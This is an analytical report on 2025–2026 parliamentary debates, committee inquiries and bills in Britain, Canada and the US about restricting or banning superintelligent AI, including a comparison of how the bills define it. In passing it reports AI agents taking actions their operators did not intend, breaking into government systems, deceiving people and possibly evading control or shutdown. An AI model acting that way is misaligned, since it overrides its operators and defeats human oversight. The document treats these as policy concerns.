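Clement-Jones made the best argument for restricting development, because it directly answered government policy. Ministers want to regulate how people use AI, but he argued that a system more intelligent than its regulators in every field could not be controlled sector by sector, so the state would have to act before anyone built it. This argument depends on the claim that no method exists for controlling such a system. Stevenson assumed that a regulator with enough staff and powers could cope, and worried mainly that Ofcom, the communications regulator, lacked both.

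Supporters of a moratorium also had to show that countries could agree on one. Hunt reminded the House that the United States and the Soviet Union had reached a major nuclear treaty in the 1980s, and that nearly every country had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. These examples show that rivals can sign treaties during times of tension, but they are weaker evidence that a government would give up a technology it expects to bring wealth and military advantage.

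Markham gave the strongest opposing speech. North Korea built nuclear weapons even though they require huge facilities, enriched uranium and the resources of a state, and other countries can see the work going on. Markham said superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. Markham was worried about Western countries building it, but more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda doing so while the West held back. Markham preferred heavy spending on checking that models share human aims, and on a "kill switch" that Britain could offer to the world.

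Markham's argument has two weaknesses. Hunt had asked for an international moratorium and Foster for verifiable commitments from all the main AI powers, so the objection to a one-sided moratorium did not apply to either. Markham also gave no evidence that superintelligence would be cheap or easy to hide, and Goldsmith had described the opposite three weeks earlier. If Goldsmith is right about chips and data centres, inspectors would have something to look for. If better algorithms make hardware less important, Markham's fear becomes more reasonable, because even an agreement that everyone signed would be hard to check. Much of the peers' disagreement depended on this technical question, which they could not settle in four-minute speeches.

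In reply, Lloyd repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, and said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and tracked abilities that might help AI evade human control. The government was also putting money into research on keeping AI under control, through a £15 million fund. The minister ended by saying that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI and helped to shape the technology. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reported this as a dismissal of Hunt's request. That seems fair, although Lloyd did not explicitly refuse the request or use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence".

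On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked about the timing of superintelligence. Leong answered that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would have significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Berger thanked Leong for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years. This went well beyond Leong's answer, which had reported the view of some experts, but Leong did not correct it. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, if at all. Neither Leong nor Ranger named the experts.

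Once again nobody called for a ban. Berger wanted independent tests of AI before and after release, and asked when regulation would come. Tarassenko wanted a working group of experts on superintelligent AI. Viscount Colville, who has no party, asked about copying a Californian law that makes developers publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Ranger came closest to the opposite view, asking how small British AI companies could win more government contracts. Leong, the minister, promised to legislate where necessary. The minister said that the AI Security Institute tested models against "clear red lines", including deception and the ability to copy themselves, but did not say what would happen to a model that crossed one.

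### From superintelligence to AI legislation

By the summer, peers were asking about AI law in general. On 4 June the Conservative Lord Holmes opened a Grand Committee debate on the case for a single AI regulation bill covering every sector (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the exchange of 16 July, nine peers questioned the government about AI legislation, on subjects including copyright, schools, civil service jobs and autonomous weapons. Two of them were Holmes and Clement-Jones, identifiable from the business interests they declared, and at least two others were Labour peers.

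Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the whole of an exchange on AI regulation in which no one spoke for or against a ban. The peer who opened it pointed out that the AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to cooperate, and asked when regulation would come. The minister defended "context-specific regulation" and promised a bill meant to make regulation support growth. Clement-Jones wanted Britain to follow Australia, which was adopting mandatory standards. Holmes argued that separate rules for each sector leave gaps in accountability and make the law less clear for investors and citizens. One peer asked whether the new prime minister knew of this approach and supported it, but the minister's answer did not address this.

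July's ten-minute session on a general question is weak evidence that peers had lost interest in superintelligence, and less than two months later Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to ban it. Still, the subject had no regular slot on the timetable. In October Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked whether the Lords might try out a recurring question on AI because the technology was moving so fast. According to the reply in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee responsible had no plans to do so, because members could already use urgent and topical questions. Members who want to raise superintelligence must therefore still compete for time with every other subject.

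### Whether the government's answer changed

Ministers' answers on AI regulation hardly changed between January and September 2026. In September, Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but did not mention superintelligence. He wrote that Britain was "committed to a context-based regulatory approach" and that existing regulators would deal with most AI at the point of use. Lloyd had given an almost identical answer on 29 January.

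Ministers' account of the danger had begun to change by then. In January Lloyd had treated superintelligence as something that might not be possible. On 7 September, the day before Sobel's speech, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents took serious actions their operators did not intend. In each case people had set the task and the agent had decided how to do it, working for hours or days with little or no supervision. The statement also reported that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan concluded that people's ability to control these systems had to advance as fast as the systems did.

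Narayan's warning was about events that had already happened, and it came with a long passage on growth. The minister was not yet sympathetic to the campaigners. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported Narayan's view that the government had to find a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism".

The larger change came on 30 November, in a committee rather than the chamber. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI without people in the loop. According to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham wanted that day to be seen as the start of "a new conversation about AI". He read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent the day before. The institute wrote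 that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. PoliticsHome put Burnham's warning that people might be unable to keep up in its headline, *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026).

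Two days later Narayan went further. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reported that the minister had suggested he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction. Fairfax's first demand in January was that the government publicly recognise this threat. A minister's remark is weaker than a formal statement of policy, but this one was much closer to what Fairfax wanted than anything Leong or Lloyd had said.

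Fairfax's other two demands, a British ban and an international one, had not been met. Stan reported the government's rejection of Sobel's bill in September, and Burnham's new international plan did not include a prohibition. By early December ministers were describing much the same danger as the supporters of a ban, but still proposing a different response. The new evidence from the summer and the institute's letter probably explain the change in how ministers described the danger better than the parliamentary questions do, since the questions had begun in January and the answers had stayed the same until the incidents.

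### The date of Ben Lake's debate

Ben Lake returned to the subject in the autumn of 2026, but the exact date is unclear. On 26 October, Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reported that Lake would use a debate that evening to ask the government to restrict superintelligent AI and seek an international agreement. The official agenda for that day, UK Parliament's *Order Paper for Monday 26 October 2026* (2026), does not include the debate. It lists a bill on unsafe cladding as the main business in the chamber and Josh Newbury's debate on services for children in care as the closing debate. None of the Westminster Hall debates was about AI either. Lake's debate may have been postponed after the article was written, or the article may have had the wrong date.

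*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) gives the better date for the debate, Thursday 19 November. It describes the event as a Backbench Business debate, for which a cross-party committee of MPs chooses the subject. Lake planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence", and wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to win other countries' support. He had also prepared new evidence, including reports that AI agents had broken into government systems in Australia and the United States.

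Davies wrote before the debate was due to begin. Searches found no transcript or later report, so it is not known whether the debate went ahead, how many MPs attended or what the minister replied. It is also unclear whether Lake still wanted a full prohibition, as in December 2025, because a call to "restrict" development could mean a ban, licences or safety tests.

The headline calls this the "first Commons debate" on the subject, which is wrong if Westminster Hall counts, because MPs, including Lake, had debated AI safety there 11 months earlier. The article itself makes a narrower claim, that this was the first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI. That may be true, but the claim comes from Lake's side and depends on how one distinguishes advanced AI from AI in general. Sobel had already spoken about superintelligence in the chamber in September, though a speech introducing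 a bill under the Ten Minute Rule is not usually called a debate.

### Speeches and motions in other legislatures

In the United States, Sanders argued for a ban on the Senate floor in early December 2026, about ten weeks after he and Casar announced their bill. The speech is little evidence of other senators' views. Searches found no full transcript and no sign that either chamber of Congress had voted on a motion about superintelligence.

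A motion in the Scottish Parliament dates from October 2024, more than a year before the Westminster Hall debate and at about the time ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians for meetings. Searches did not find the motion's text, its supporters or any debate on it, so it is unclear whether it reflected one member's concern or had wider support there.

Searches found no debate, question or motion specifically about superintelligence on the floor of the national parliaments of Canada, Ireland, Germany, Australia or Japan, or in the European Parliament. The only activity found in Canada was in committee hearings and through ControlAI's statement, and the only activity found in Germany was a single signature. Members of these chambers may still have raised the subject, because a search for "superintelligence" can easily miss a speech that uses another term, such as Lake's "runaway machine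 intelligence". A short remark in a long debate on AI is even harder to find, especially in German or Japanese.

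## What committees have heard and recommended

Parliamentary committees can question outside experts at length, and in Britain and Canada they can then agree on a report that asks the government to act. Superintelligence has come up in hearings in both countries and in the United States. In September 2026 a British committee recommended a prohibition, but it gave the recommendation little prominence and left it out of its press release.

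### From testimony to a recommendation

After the last hearing of a British inquiry, the chair and the committee's staff draft a report. The members go through the draft in private, paragraph by paragraph, and any of them can propose a change. If they cannot agree, they vote, and the formal minutes record the result.

A committee report that calls for a ban is better evidence of support than a speech that does so. An MP can give a speech without anyone's consent, but getting a sentence into a report takes a majority of the committee, which usually means winning over some members of other parties. However, a long report can contain sentences that most members gave little thought to.

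A government may reject all of a committee's recommendations in its reply. A committee of the Canadian House of Commons can ask for a reply within 120 days, and members who disagree with a report can attach a dissenting opinion. US congressional committees often hold a hearing without writing a report, and the president's officials have no general duty to respond to a report.

### The British inquiry into AI and human rights

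In July 2025, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has up to six members from each House, began examining whether existing law was enough to protect people's rights as AI spread. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten public hearings, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). When the report came out, the committee had six Labour members, three Conservatives, two Liberal Democrats and Lord Alton, who had no party.

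Alton, who chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights' hearings, raised the subject of extinction early in its inquiry into artificial intelligence. In a post reproduced in *joint committee on human rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025), he recalled quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats at a hearing that October.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights discussed superintelligence at length on 17 December 2025 (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The witnesses were Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who studies AI's effects on work and education. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had just been sent *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book against building superintelligence, and had read only the introduction. He called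 the right to life the most fundamental human right and asked the witnesses how worried they were on a scale of one to ten. Yampolskiy answered 11. Mollick answered four or five, but said this should not discourage the committee from listening to "the 11s".

Yampolskiy said prediction markets, where people bet on future events, pointed to human-level AI between 2027 and 2030, and he thought a 90% chance of it in that period was reasonable. He said recursive self-improvement would probably lead to superintelligence soon after. He compared the gap in understanding between people and a superintelligent system to the gap between squirrels and people. He argued that the best course was never to build such a system, because no company had published a credible account of how it would control one.

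Mollick was more sceptical that superintelligence would arrive, and expected AI to stay very good at some tasks and poor at others. He also doubted that anyone could forecast its progress. In 2022 the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and people in the field gave it 8%. Two companies' systems won gold in 2025. These errors weaken Yampolskiy's argument from prediction markets, but they hardly support waiting, because progress was faster than the forecasters expected.

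Lord Murray, a Conservative peer, asked how anyone could stop superintelligence from being developed. Yampolskiy said no single tool would be enough. He argued that company heads have an interest in staying alive and can still make fortunes from narrow AI, and that governments can ban development on their own territory. He also suggested looking at the training data, since a system for biology can learn from DNA alone, while general superintelligence would need almost all available data. A regulator could apply this test before training started, but on its own it would also catch ordinary chatbots, which developers already train on very broad data. Yampolskiy said such measures would at best delay the problem.

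Lord Dholakia ended by asking each witness for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted the committee to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat, and to ban its development in Britain and, with other countries' help, everywhere else. He would let research restart if people found a way to control such a system indefinitely. Mollick wanted a fast-moving policy body that keeps up with the newest models, and public investment in a few useful areas, such as AI tutors.

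In January the committee turned to safety measures. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, the member opening the session said the committee had heard a lot about the dangers and now wanted solutions, "if there are any". At the last hearing, on 25 February 2026, members questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and executives from Meta and Microsoft. The topics included existential risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

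### One sentence on superintelligence

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026. Most of it is about harm that AI already does. The summary's examples include sexual deepfakes, prisoner profiling that falls hardest on ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee concluded that the law is patchy and lets powerful developers pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It asked for a dedicated AI bill and a single independent regulator.

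Several of these proposals would affect the most advanced models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block those they consider too dangerous. Under its plan, high-risk systems would need advance approval, and everyone in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights.

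Superintelligence appears in the report but not in its summary or press release. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the passage. The committee recommends banning the use of AI for subliminal techniques, for inferring people's emotions, and for improper profiling or use of biometric data. It would also prohibit the "development and provision of very powerful AI systems" that risk causing widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". It gives artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence as examples.

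This passage is closest to a conditional prohibition. On the most natural reading, the committee would ban a superintelligent system because it might escape control, so it might let a developer go ahead after showing that the system would not escape. The passage is broader than Sobel's bill in that it also covers AGI. It would also ban development, whereas the government wants to regulate most AI at the point of use.

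The committee presents the ban on powerful systems as a consequence of banning certain practices, but a rule against reading people's emotions does not imply a rule against building superintelligence. According to Rijo, the list of banned practices would depend on a public consultation, and the committee's report contains no draft clauses. The contents list published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights shows that the section on prohibitions takes up only about a page of a report with more than 80.

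The Lords communications committee had earlier given existential risk slightly more space but took it less seriously. In a Lords debate republished as Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger complained that the committee had given the risk seven paragraphs out of 259, which suggested to him that it was not very worried.

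Some press coverage linked the human rights report to fear of extinction. The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026) opened by describing the report as following "surging market panic" about the subject. This is misleading about the report's origins, because the inquiry had begun 14 months earlier and its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. But someone who read only the press release would wrongly conclude that the committee had ignored superintelligence.

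The sentence could reflect Alex Sobel's own bill to ban superintelligence, which he had introduced six days before the report came out. He chaired the committee by September and may well have influenced the draft. But Alton was still chair when Yampolskiy asked for a ban, and Rijo reports that Alton also presided on 9 September, when ten members agreed the text. At least some members of other parties were therefore willing to leave the sentence in.

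The government's reply was due by mid-November. *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence, states that the deadline has passed "with no commitments". This could mean that ministers had replied without promising anything, or that they had not replied. Late replies are common. Stan reported that the government had already rejected Sobel's bill by the day after the report was published, so it would probably reject the sentence on superintelligence too.

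### The Canadian ethics committee

The Canadian House of Commons ethics committee voted in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. On 26 January 2026 it heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada (Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2026).

Tessari L'Allié told members that companies were competing to build AI smarter than people and admitted they would not know how to control it. A country can recover from a nuclear meltdown, he said, but there might be no second chance with such a system. He made four requests:

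- The cabinet should treat smarter-than-human AI as a top priority and work on it with opposition parties and the provinces.
- Canada should lead international talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative.
- The government should help displaced workers, ban deepfakes and protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.
- The country should hold public hearings on its future with AI.

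None of the four was a ban, but Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois raised the possibility of stopping development. He noted that much of the plan was about defence, such as protecting power grids and countering drones, and asked whether that was a losing strategy against ever stronger systems. He also asked whether it wouldn't be necessary to stop developing systems "more powerful than our defences". Tessari L'Allié agreed, and said that in the long run only an international solution could prevent the creation of such systems, "at least until we're able to control them". This exchange is a rare case of a legislator pushing a witness towards a ban. A little over four months later, the Bloc's MPs backed ControlAI's call for a treaty to prohibit superintelligence.

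Other members were more interested in current problems. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action and how to keep fear from driving policy. Tessari L'Allié conceded that today's harms, including suicides linked to chatbots, did not by themselves justify a response from the whole government, but said they mattered because of where the technology was heading. Barrett replied that Parliament might have to deal with those harms first. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, asked about dependence on foreign technology, and Michael Cooper, another Conservative, asked about teenagers and AI companions.

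It is unclear whether the committee has since adopted any of the four requests as a recommendation. Members of three parties were willing to discuss the danger seriously at the hearing, but only Thériault, in his first turn, spent most of his time on it.

### A congressional hearing about China

In the United States, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party raised superintelligence themselves at a hearing on AI on 25 June 2025. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a country, possibly the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and leave the world to deal with an independent AGI or superintelligence. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released before people knew it was safe. He also said he was working on a bill about AGI.

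Tokuda's question treated loss of control as a danger that rivals share, although the committee exists to examine competition with China, which is the usual argument against slowing down, and the hearing's title included the claim that American AI must lead. The committee cannot send bills to the floor, so the hearing could at most influence what its members did elsewhere.

### Why committees adopt less than witnesses request

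| Witness | Request | What the committee did |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, Britain | Ban uncontrolled general superintelligence | Recommended prohibiting very powerful systems that might evade control, with the details of its prohibitions left to a consultation |
| Yampolskiy, Britain | Declare it a national security threat | Not in the summary or press release |
| Mollick, Britain | Create a fast policy body close to the newest models | Recommended a single regulator able to set codes of practice |
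| Mollick, Britain | Invest in tools such as AI tutors | Not in the summary or press release |
| Tessari L'Allié, Canada | Cabinet priority, treaty talks, resilience and public hearings | Unclear |

The British committee accepted, at least in principle, the most radical request it heard in December, a ban on superintelligence, but did not give it the priority Yampolskiy wanted. He had said there was no time to make superintelligence safe. The committee left superintelligence out of its summary and put the ban in the same consultation as biometric profiling.

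This is partly because the committee examines human rights, so it has to fit a witness who says that a system could kill everyone alongside many others who describe people losing work or privacy now. Those other witnesses can point to victims, while Yampolskiy and Tessari L'Allié could offer only tests, forecasts and the companies' own admissions. Barrett's request for evidence shows that a legislator who is not yet convinced can find such support insufficient.

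Some British witnesses wanted a broader law that would also cover existing AI. The government had described its promised AI bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and in October 2025 one witness complained, according to a UK Parliament transcript, that such a bill would be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. The committee responded by asking for a law that covers all AI according to its risk. That would fill the gap, but it would also make superintelligence one item in a very large bill, and ministers could drop it and still claim to have accepted most of the report.

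## How the bills define superintelligence

The bills contain their own definitions of superintelligence, which differ a good deal. Without a definition, a court could not apply a ban on AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work, because it would not know which people to compare the AI with, how much of the work counts as "nearly all" or who measures the AI's performance.

A ban that relied on the Trump administration's usage of "superintelligence" could cover every chatbot, so American legislators have an extra reason to define the term. In September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, Roll Call reported, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to do the same. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*)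 but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). The 60 days ran out in late November, but the term was still causing confusion on 6 December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### The British draft: damage to the state

The British definition makes no comparison with human ability. It comes from ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the campaign group's published draft. Under clause 3, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it meets three conditions:

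1. It is an AI system, meaning that it can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance.
2. It can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom.
3. It can do so because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work.

Almost any modern AI meets the first condition, including a spam filter that learns from its mistakes, so the other two largely determine which systems qualify. The test is only what a system is able to do, whether or not it has harmed anyone and whatever its owner intends.

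The five verbs set very different standards. A system would need enormous power to neutralise the armed forces, but far less to circumvent the police, which ordinary burglars manage to do. The condition about serious damage excludes minor cases, such as a program that helps shoplifters avoid patrols. A system that could circumvent the intelligence services and shut down the electricity grid might well qualify as superintelligence, even if it could do nothing else well.

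This approach avoids arguments about what intelligence is, and it fits the sponsors' fear that people will lose control of AI. But clause 3 does not require the system to act by itself, so an AI weapon controlled by a hostile state could count as superintelligence, even though Sobel's case for a ban was about systems that nobody controls. The definition is also hard to test, because a laboratory can measure how well a model breaks into a practice network but cannot safely find out whether it would defeat the British state.

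### The American bill: comparison with people

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 in the Senate, would make a system illegal if it meets either of two tests. The first compares the system with people. The second, which is closer to the British approach, is whether the system could destroy or disempower humanity.

The wording appears to have changed between the announcement on 3 September and the unveiling of the bill on 23 September. The earlier version comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), Roll Call and Cappelletti describe the bill's text.

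| Element | Sponsors' summary, 3 September | Reports of the bill's text |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range" of domains or tasks | Most domains or tasks |
| Potential ability | Includes systems that people can easily modify to reach that level | No mention |
| Power over people | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
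| Precursors | A new agency supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities | Six traits, any one of which makes a system illegal |

A bill that defines superintelligence as AI that can "match" humans would also ban AGI. That could include OpenAI's Astra, which is already on sale, if the company's president is right that it may qualify as AGI. A definition that refers to "a broad range" of tasks is also looser than one that refers to "most" tasks. A model that equals people at translation, programming, exams and legal research arguably covers a broad range of tasks, even if it fails at many others.

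The bill as introduced probably requires a system to exceed human ability, since three separate reports describe it that way. A statement from Sanders's office also used "surpass", according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. But people who summarise bills sometimes miss the difference between exceeding human ability and matching it. CongressDocket, a website that explains legislation, uses "superhuman" to describe a definition in Hawley's 2025 bill that also covers AI that only equals people. Reporters could have made the same mistake.

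Removing "match" would not settle which people a system has to beat. Today's leading models outperform an average adult at many mental tasks, but the best specialist at far fewer. If courts used the average adult as the standard, the American definition could cover systems that few researchers would call superintelligent. A supporter might welcome this, arguing that a human-level system that can do AI research may not stay at human level for long.

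### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, is the bill that Hawley proposed with Blumenthal a year earlier. Its definition of superintelligence has three elements:

- The AI can operate on its own for long periods.
- It can match or exceed human cognition across most domains.
- It could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

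This definition appears to require a system to meet all three criteria, so it is narrower than the one in the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, although both include the word "match". It would exclude an AGI that could not alter itself.

Much less depends on the definition in S. 2938, because the bill does not ban superintelligence. Its testing programme would only advise Congress on what to do if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Developers' duties depend on how much computation they used in training. According to CongressDocket, the threshold is more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The energy secretary could propose a different test, subject to approval by Congress. Counting operations is much easier than measuring intelligence, but the count is a poor measure of what a model can do, and better algorithms let developers build more capable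 models with the same amount of computation.

### Precursors in the two prohibition bills

The two prohibition bills also restrict precursors, the steps on the way to superintelligence, because by the time a system could overpower an army, it could presumably resist a regulator too. Some people in the industry share part of this reasoning. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

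The British draft has three kinds of precursor, and treats each differently.

**Resources** are measurable inputs that developers cannot do without. The minister must list compute as a resource, meaning the capacity of chips and machines built mainly for AI work. The draft sets no limit on how much compute a developer may use. Suppliers that the minister designates must record who gets compute, how much and, as far as the supplier knows, why.

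**Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The minister must list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into doing serious harm to themselves, others or the country
- getting enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing, making or obtaining dangerous technology

The examples of dangerous technology include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm", a description broad enough to include any car. The definition of manipulation is more careful because it excludes speech and opinions that the European Convention on Human Rights protects, so persuading someone to voice an extreme view would not count.

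A skill counts only if the system can use it without a person meaningfully directing the important steps. A user who only hands over a password and types the commands the system generates is not directing those steps.

The draft outlaws work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills and requires developers to take precautions against such improvements, but it does not outlaw a system simply for having one of the skills.

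**Accelerants** are research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The minister must list automated AI research and development as an accelerant, which includes generating training data and designing AI chips as well as building models. The ban applies when the AI works with "material autonomy", meaning that it decides or strongly influences the goals, designs or methods, and that no person specified or approved them before each important stage. The definition of autonomy mistakenly refers to its own subsection instead of the one about automated research, but Parliament could easily correct this.

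Ministers could add to all three lists, although new skills and accelerants would need Parliament's approval.

The American bill has a single list. According to Del Schlangen in Reason, a libertarian magazine, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and names six. Schlangen and Roll Call between them identify five:

- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
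- hacking into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The sixth trait may be the ability to defeat a shutdown command, which the sponsors' summary gives as an example of a dangerous capability. Any one trait is enough to make a system illegal to develop, own, fund or use, even inside the company that built it. Stan found that the official section-by-section summary describes the ability to modify functions as a warning sign to watch for, but Casar told reporters that the bill bans systems with such traits. Schlangen's reading of the text supports Casar.

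The British restrictions on skills and automated research apply mainly to what developers do, while the American list applies to what a system can do. A British company could go on selling a model that is already good at hacking, as long as it did not try to improve its hacking, but an American company could not keep such a model.

### A present-day model under each text

Companies already have models with some of these traits. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the use of AI to speed up AI research "especially consequential".

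Suppose a company has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Working alone, the model can find an unknown flaw in a program and write an attack that exploits it. It also runs AI experiments overnight, choosing each one based on the last, and engineers look at the results in the morning. It is better than most people at programming and mathematics but unreliable at many other things, and nobody thinks it could overthrow a government.

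| Text | Test | Does the model meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| British draft | AI system | Yes | It adapts in ways its developers did not specify |
| British draft | Superintelligence | Probably not | It can do damage, but probably cannot evade the state well enough to threaten national security |
| British draft | Compute | Yes | A designated supplier would have to record the company's use of AI chips |
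| British draft | Hacking skill | Yes | It carries out the important steps itself |
| British draft | Three other skills | Not on these facts | It might show them in further tests |
| British draft | Automated AI research | Yes | It chooses experiments that nobody has approved |
| S. 5493 | Exceeds people in most domains | Probably not | It is too uneven |
| S. 5493 | Matches people in a broad range (summary only) | Probably | It equals most people at many tasks |
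| S. 5493 | Can destroy or disempower humanity | No | It is not powerful enough |
| S. 5493 | Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Probably | It does part of the work unaided |
| S. 5493 | Hacks into computers | Yes | It can write and use an attack |
| S. 5493 | Deceives people | Probably | Any fluent model can write a convincing lie |
| S. 5493 | Modifies its own functions | Unclear | It helps to design its successor but does not alter itself |
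| S. 5493 | Helps to design weapons | Not on these facts | It might do so in further tests |
| S. 5493 | Advanced AI, at 10²⁵ operations or more | Yes | Its training took 20 times as many |
| S. 2938 | Works alone for long periods | Probably | It runs experiments all night |
| S. 2938 | Matches or exceeds people in most domains | Unclear | It depends on which people and which tasks |
| S. 2938 | Could modify itself to escape control | Probably not | It shows no such ability |
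| S. 2938 | Advanced AI, above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Its training took twice as many |

The model is probably not a superintelligence under any of the three texts, but each would treat it very differently. S. 2938 would require the company to put the model through federal tests. The British draft would let the company keep the model, but would outlaw the overnight research and any deliberate attempt to make the model better at hacking. The American prohibition bill would outlaw the model.

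Under the British bill, the research would be lawful if an engineer approved the design of each experiment before it ran, because the model would no longer have material autonomy. This change would make little difference under the American bill, which concerns the model's capacity rather than how the company uses it.

The British draft is harder to apply to a company that sets out to build an AI that is better at programming in general and finds that it is also better at hacking. The company did not intend to improve a precursor skill, but the draft presumes a substantial risk wherever someone's work has materially improved one, and the company could be guilty if a reasonable developer would not have gone ahead. Ordinary progress in programming could therefore bring a company within the ban, because finding flaws takes much the same knowledge as fixing them.

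Without the precursor clauses, the British draft would not restrict this company until it came close to building something that could damage the security of the state. The American bill would still pause the company's work, because the model exceeds the limit of 10²⁵ operations, but the company could apply for permission to continue once the pause ended. The precursor clauses extend a ban on a hypothetical future system to work that companies are doing now.

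### Whether the American bill outlaws AI already in use

Schlangen argues from the sponsors' own words that the American bill would make today's leading models illegal. In announcing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits, so Schlangen's conclusion follows if the sponsors are right about today's models.

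The argument is very strong on hacking, because the reported wording does not distinguish slight ability from great ability. It is somewhat weaker on AI research. The phrase "automate or greatly accelerate the process" could mean automating all of it, which present models cannot do. A model that does part of the work would then count only if it greatly accelerated the rest. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether a doubling is "great".

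Deception may be the broadest trait. CICERO, the Diplomacy-playing system that Iqbal Mohamed described to MPs, deceived people but was nowhere near able to conquer the world. A court might hold that a game-playing program's deception could not "lead to" superintelligence, but a developer would have to risk prosecution to get that ruling.

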